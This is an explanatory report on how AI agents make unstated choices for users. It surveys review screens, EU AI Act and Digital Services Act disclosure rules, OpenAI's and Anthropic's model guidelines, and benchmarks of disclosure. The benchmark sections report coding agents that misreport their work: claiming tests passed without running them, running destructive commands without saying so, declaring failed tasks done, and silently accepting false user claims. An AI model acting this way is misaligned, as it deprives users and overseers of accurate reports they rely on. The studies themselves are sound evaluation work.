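A review screen can show the full log, a summary of the agent's assumptions, or only the choices with serious consequences. The full log leaves out the least, and participants in the second Magentic-UI study ranked the original trace best for checking an answer, but few people will read it all. *HANSEL* (2026), which concerns checking the work of web agents, criticises existing tools for treating verification as passive reading of logs, screenshots and explanations, which leaves the user to find and connect the relevant pieces.

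A summary of assumptions is shorter and can reveal choices the user did not know about, but it can seem complete when it isn't. Two participants in the third Magentic-UI study took a short or empty list as a sign that something was missing, but other users may be reassured by one.

Showing only the consequential choices requires the least reading, but someone has to decide which choices are consequential. If the software leaves out an important one, it has made another choice without telling the user. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off for one choice that matters to the user.

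| Screen | Chance that the choice appears | Chance that she acts on it if it appears | Chance that she corrects it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full log | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| All assumptions | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Consequential choices only | 60% | 80% | 48% |

The shortest screen does best here, but only because the filter catches 60% of the important choices. If it caught fewer than 50%, the list of all assumptions would be better.

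Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models could do this filtering for programming work. In one test, they deleted requirements from a program's description and asked the model to find the behaviour the description no longer covered. In another, they changed a program's behaviour without making its existing tests fail. An example would be accepting answers with a similar meaning where the description required an exact match.

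A third test used 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to a decision. Each model had to identify that decision and find the evidence for it. None of the eight models scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures, even with a tool that organised the evidence. The tool improved most scores, so a better-organised record seems to help models as well as people.

In the real sessions, the right answers came from users' complaints, so a decision that the user never noticed could not become a target, however much it mattered. The deleted requirements and altered programs partly make up for this gap, since the researchers knew about those choices in advance.

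Sabouri and colleagues, by contrast, argue from their work on Pista that people need to take part in decisions as they happen, and that better screens for reviewing them afterwards are not enough. Taking part makes sense for choices that are hard to undo, but it uses up much of the time people hoped to save by leaving the agent to work alone.

Even a very good model cannot always tell which choices matter, because that can depend on the user. A resident discount at the aquarium would change the answer for a family from Seattle but not for one from Oregon. For a choice like this, the agent could calculate the saving both ways. If the results differ, the screen can show both figures and ask where the family lives. Otherwise, it can leave the question out.

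## Rules that require disclosure, and tests of whether AI models comply

The EU's AI Act would not require the agent that compared aquarium prices to ask where the family lived, or to disclose that it had assumed a location. The Act's disclosure duties mostly concern what a system is and how it works in general, and the most demanding ones apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have set broader expectations for their own models, and researchers have begun to test whether models report what they did.

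### What European law requires

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it in their work. A traveller who uses an assistant to plan her own holiday is neither. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. Hotel booking, ordinary programming and general questions to a chatbot are not classed as high-risk, so most of the silent choices AI systems make fall outside the strictest rules.

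Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how to interpret its output. A hospital could learn from these instructions how well a diagnostic tool performs in general, but a doctor would not necessarily learn that the tool had filled in a missing test result for a particular patient.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to interpret and override a system's output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

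Article 50 covers more than high-risk systems. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties don't help a traveller who knows she is using an AI assistant and wants to know what it chose for her. A chatbot provider can also comply without naming the model behind each answer.

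The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, is more relevant to silent choices. Article 27 covers recommender systems, the software online platforms use to decide what to show people and in what order. Platforms must state the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways to order results, it must let users switch between them at any time, with a control that is easy to reach from the list itself.

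The explanation is at level 8 of the disclosure scale, because few people will look for it in the terms and conditions. The control beside the list is more useful, but Article 27 does not require a platform to offer more than one ordering. Article 38 requires the very largest platforms to offer at least one ordering that does not rely on profiling the user. If an AI assistant reads the list for the traveller, she may never see the control.

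| Provision | Who must act | Who benefits | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | People who oversee the system | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of chatbots and generative AI, and some deployers | People who use the system or see its output | 2 August 2026 |
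| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | Their users | 17 February 2024 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the compliance dates for high-risk systems in July 2026. In its recitals, lawmakers cite the late preparation of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. Stand-alone systems for uses such as employment and credit assessment had been due to comply by 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for these uses and 12 months for products.

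Article 50 kept the Act's general starting date, which appears in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Providers of generative systems that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

Some products may never come under Articles 13 and 14 in full. The amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the European Commission limit these articles where the safety law for a product protects people at least as well. The articles do not apply directly to AI in civil aircraft, though regulators must take them into account when they write aviation rules. The amendments also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies must still support employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

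### Whether awareness makes people check

Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, is apparently the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that providers will simply tell overseers that the bias exists. This would probably do little about silent choices, since in Skitka's research even training people about the bias did not reduce omission errors.

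The duty also falls on a company that controls only some of the causes of automation bias. A provider can change the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls each overseer's caseload, fatigue and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty because Article 26 requires them to provide competent and well-supported overseers. That reading is plausible, although Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

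Breaches would be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision is seldom enough to show that bias caused it. A court would probably have to rely on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs that an overseer approved cases faster than she could have read them.

Experts would also need to know what the right decision was, which is often disputed. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer may still judge the selection fair. Inviting one more woman would make the two rates equal.

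Laux and Ruschemeier nevertheless argue that a provider does not meet its duty just by issuing a notice. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a measure meant to make people aware has to work, and a provider that never finds out whether it works has not met the requirement. If awareness alone is too weak, they argue, companies must take other measures that research supports. They propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of that research.

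This reply answers the claim that the law demands only a notice, but it doesn't make breaches much easier to prove. The most direct evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement, for example by planting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing of this general kind could be the gold standard, but they expect regulators to be reluctant to adopt it because of the cost. Providers could also make overseers so distrustful that they reject correct outputs.

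Another weakness is how the Act classifies systems as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude from its own assessment that a system for a listed use is not high-risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. This exemption depends on the person not deferring to the system, which automation bias puts in doubt. Article 14 does not apply to exempt systems, so nobody has to make their users aware of the bias.

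European data protection law takes a different approach. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender's decision rests decisively on it, even if an employee formally has the last word. A court can apply this test without finding out what the employee knew.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

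OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave. The companies also use them in training. Neither document gives users legal rights, but both deal with unstated choices more directly than the AI Act does.

OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 says that a model given an unclear request should in most cases make a reasonable attempt, state the assumptions that matter, and ask questions where appropriate. The model should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking, much like the rule q × R > I for coding agents. It should almost always ask or seek confirmation before an action with costly side effects. OpenAI's example is buying non-refundable airline tickets, so the assistant that booked the traveller's non-refundable room without asking would have fallen short of this standard.

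Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells its model Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, the constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while it continues with other work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also says Claude should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

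The companies therefore agree on when to ask, but Anthropic's advice about reversible choices also helps users who are told late, because they can still undo the choice. For example, a coding agent could put a doubtful change in a separate version of the program, and an assistant could hold a room without paying.

Both documents also cover cases where a model does less than the user asked, or something different. OpenAI wants its models to be open about their mistakes and about any action that went beyond what the user had agreed to. It uses the term "lying by omission" for deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic lets Claude decline part of a task but not present a weaker result as its best. Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector", which means saying that it isn't helping, though it doesn't have to say why. Even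 when a business restricts what Claude can do in its product, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

Neither company asks for a list of every choice, which would be unreadable. Both rely on the model to recognise which of its decisions a user would want to know about, so disclosure remains at level 9. This works best when the model has noticed that there was a choice. An assistant that takes the cheapest rate without considering any other isn't deliberately withholding anything, but the traveller still doesn't learn that there was a choice.

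### Three kinds of score

Published tests of AI models differ in whether they reward disclosure. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared what coding agents changed with what they said about the changes. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored chatbots on several behaviours, including whether they asked for missing information. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents satisfied wishes the user had not expressed.

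Roughly speaking, the three kinds of scoring would treat a hotel-booking assistant as follows.

| What the assistant does | Scored on disclosure | Scored on asking | Scored on guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the right rate and says nothing | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Picks the wrong rate and says so | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Asks which rate the traveller wants | Passes | Passes | Not possible in this test |

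### What coding agents did and what they reported

Parikh gave each agent a small program and a one-line instruction. In some scenarios, the agent could finish only part of the job, or a test conflicted with the code and the agent had to work out which was wrong. In others, the user insisted on something that the program's own documentation contradicted. Parikh ran six scenarios three times each on 14 configurations. Three were complete products (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI), and the rest were models running in OpenCode, a program that gives a model the tools it needs to act as an agent.

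Few agents took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most configurations never did so in 12 runs, while Codex and Gemini CLI each did it twice. The agents differed much more when the user made a false claim. Claude Code and the models Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along with the claim without mentioning the contradiction. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in all six of their replies.

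This test strictly measures disclosure, because an agent could do as the user asked and still avoid a bad mark by mentioning what the documentation said. It also relies on a record of the agent's actions that the agent did not write, so the agent cannot use a confident summary to hide what happened.

With only six replies per configuration, however, a clean record proves little. A configuration that goes along silently 30% of the time would still have a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of never doing so in six replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed silent every time in OpenCode but only half the time in Gemini CLI, which Parikh takes as a sign that the surrounding program affects an agent's behaviour. It may, but even if the program made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Parikh's scoring also searches for fixed phrases, so it could wrongly count as silent an agent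 that mentioned the contradiction in unexpected words.

Parikh also checked each agent's final message against its command log. He counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, executed a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations never did. Claude Code reliably told users when they were wrong but sometimes omitted or misstated its own actions. Users therefore can't assume that an agent that corrects them will also report what it did fully and accurately.

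Developers also often complain about false reports from coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, some from the collection that Baumann and colleagues had studied. With the help of an AI model, they identified 16,118 occasions when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. For example, it might say that an upload or deployment had worked, and the developer's next message would show that it hadn't.

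Misreporting made up a growing share of the breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of breakdowns per user message fell over the same period, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. When Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor and command-line agents separately, the growth in its share was not statistically significant in either group.

Some silent choices in the sessions also went wrong. In about 1,900 of the breakdowns, the developer left an important gap in the request and the agent acted on a mistaken reading of the request. One developer asked for pagination and got a page that scrolled endlessly instead of separate pages to click through. That developer could see the result, but Tang and colleagues could count a breakdown only if the developer objected in the conversation, so their figures leave out every false report by an agent that the developer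 believed.

### Asking and deferring

Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models on six behaviours. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 requests for each behaviour, and another OpenAI model, o3, scored the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for particular failings. The requests that tested whether models ask questions all lacked crucial information, and a reply that asked about something less important lost four points.

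On average, the models earned 24.2% of the available points for asking. Twelve older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. Companies can evidently build models that ask, but it is less certain that those models ask in everyday use. Claude Code seldom did in the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. One model's score also dropped with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, and companies routinely add their own instructions to their products.

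Something crucial was always missing, so a model that asked a question every time would do well. The test therefore can't show whether a model asks only when a question is worth the interruption. A model may also score poorly if it answers at once and clearly states its assumptions, which OpenAI's Model Spec often recommends. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer, and they discourage developers from treating the scores as targets.

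The tests of deferring concerned major personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job. The user asked the model to decide, promised to act on the answer, and gave a reason for not deciding alone, such as stress. The models earned 39.2% of the points on average. xAI's models scored lowest, at 17.8%, and Anthropic's scored highest, at 59.5%. A typical reply expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway. The user can see that recommendation and reject it, so it isn't a silent choice, though it may be bad advice.

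An AI model's grades for other models and itself may be unreliable, so Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies as a check. The scores from o3, the grading model, agreed moderately with the people's average, and better than one person's scores typically agreed with everyone else's. The researchers also repeated most of the grading with three other models and got much the same rankings.

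### Guessing what the user wanted

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave agents simple requests on a simulated iPhone whose settings and data contained hidden complications. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want to lose active projects or files without a backup. An agent could discover such complications by exploring the phone, but it could not ask the user anything.

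The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Its lead over GPT-5, which passed 44.9%, was well within the margin of error. To pass a scenario, a model had to meet every criterion, typically three to five. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria on average. Failures often came from acting without checking the phone's calendar, connected devices or existing settings.

These rates are a poor guide to how often agents misjudge ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, which excluded the easiest and hardest cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may guess better.

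The criteria cover what the agent did and how it left the phone, so a higher score would not mean that agents had become more open about their choices. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's wireless earbuds so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one ear. To pass, the agent must connect the earbuds, combine the left and right channels, and centre the sound balance, which the user had set far to the right. A person who hears poorly in one ear might have chosen that balance deliberately. The agent passes even if it centres the balance without telling the user. If it added "I centred your sound balance, which was set to the right", the user would know to change it back afterwards, but the agent would gain no points.
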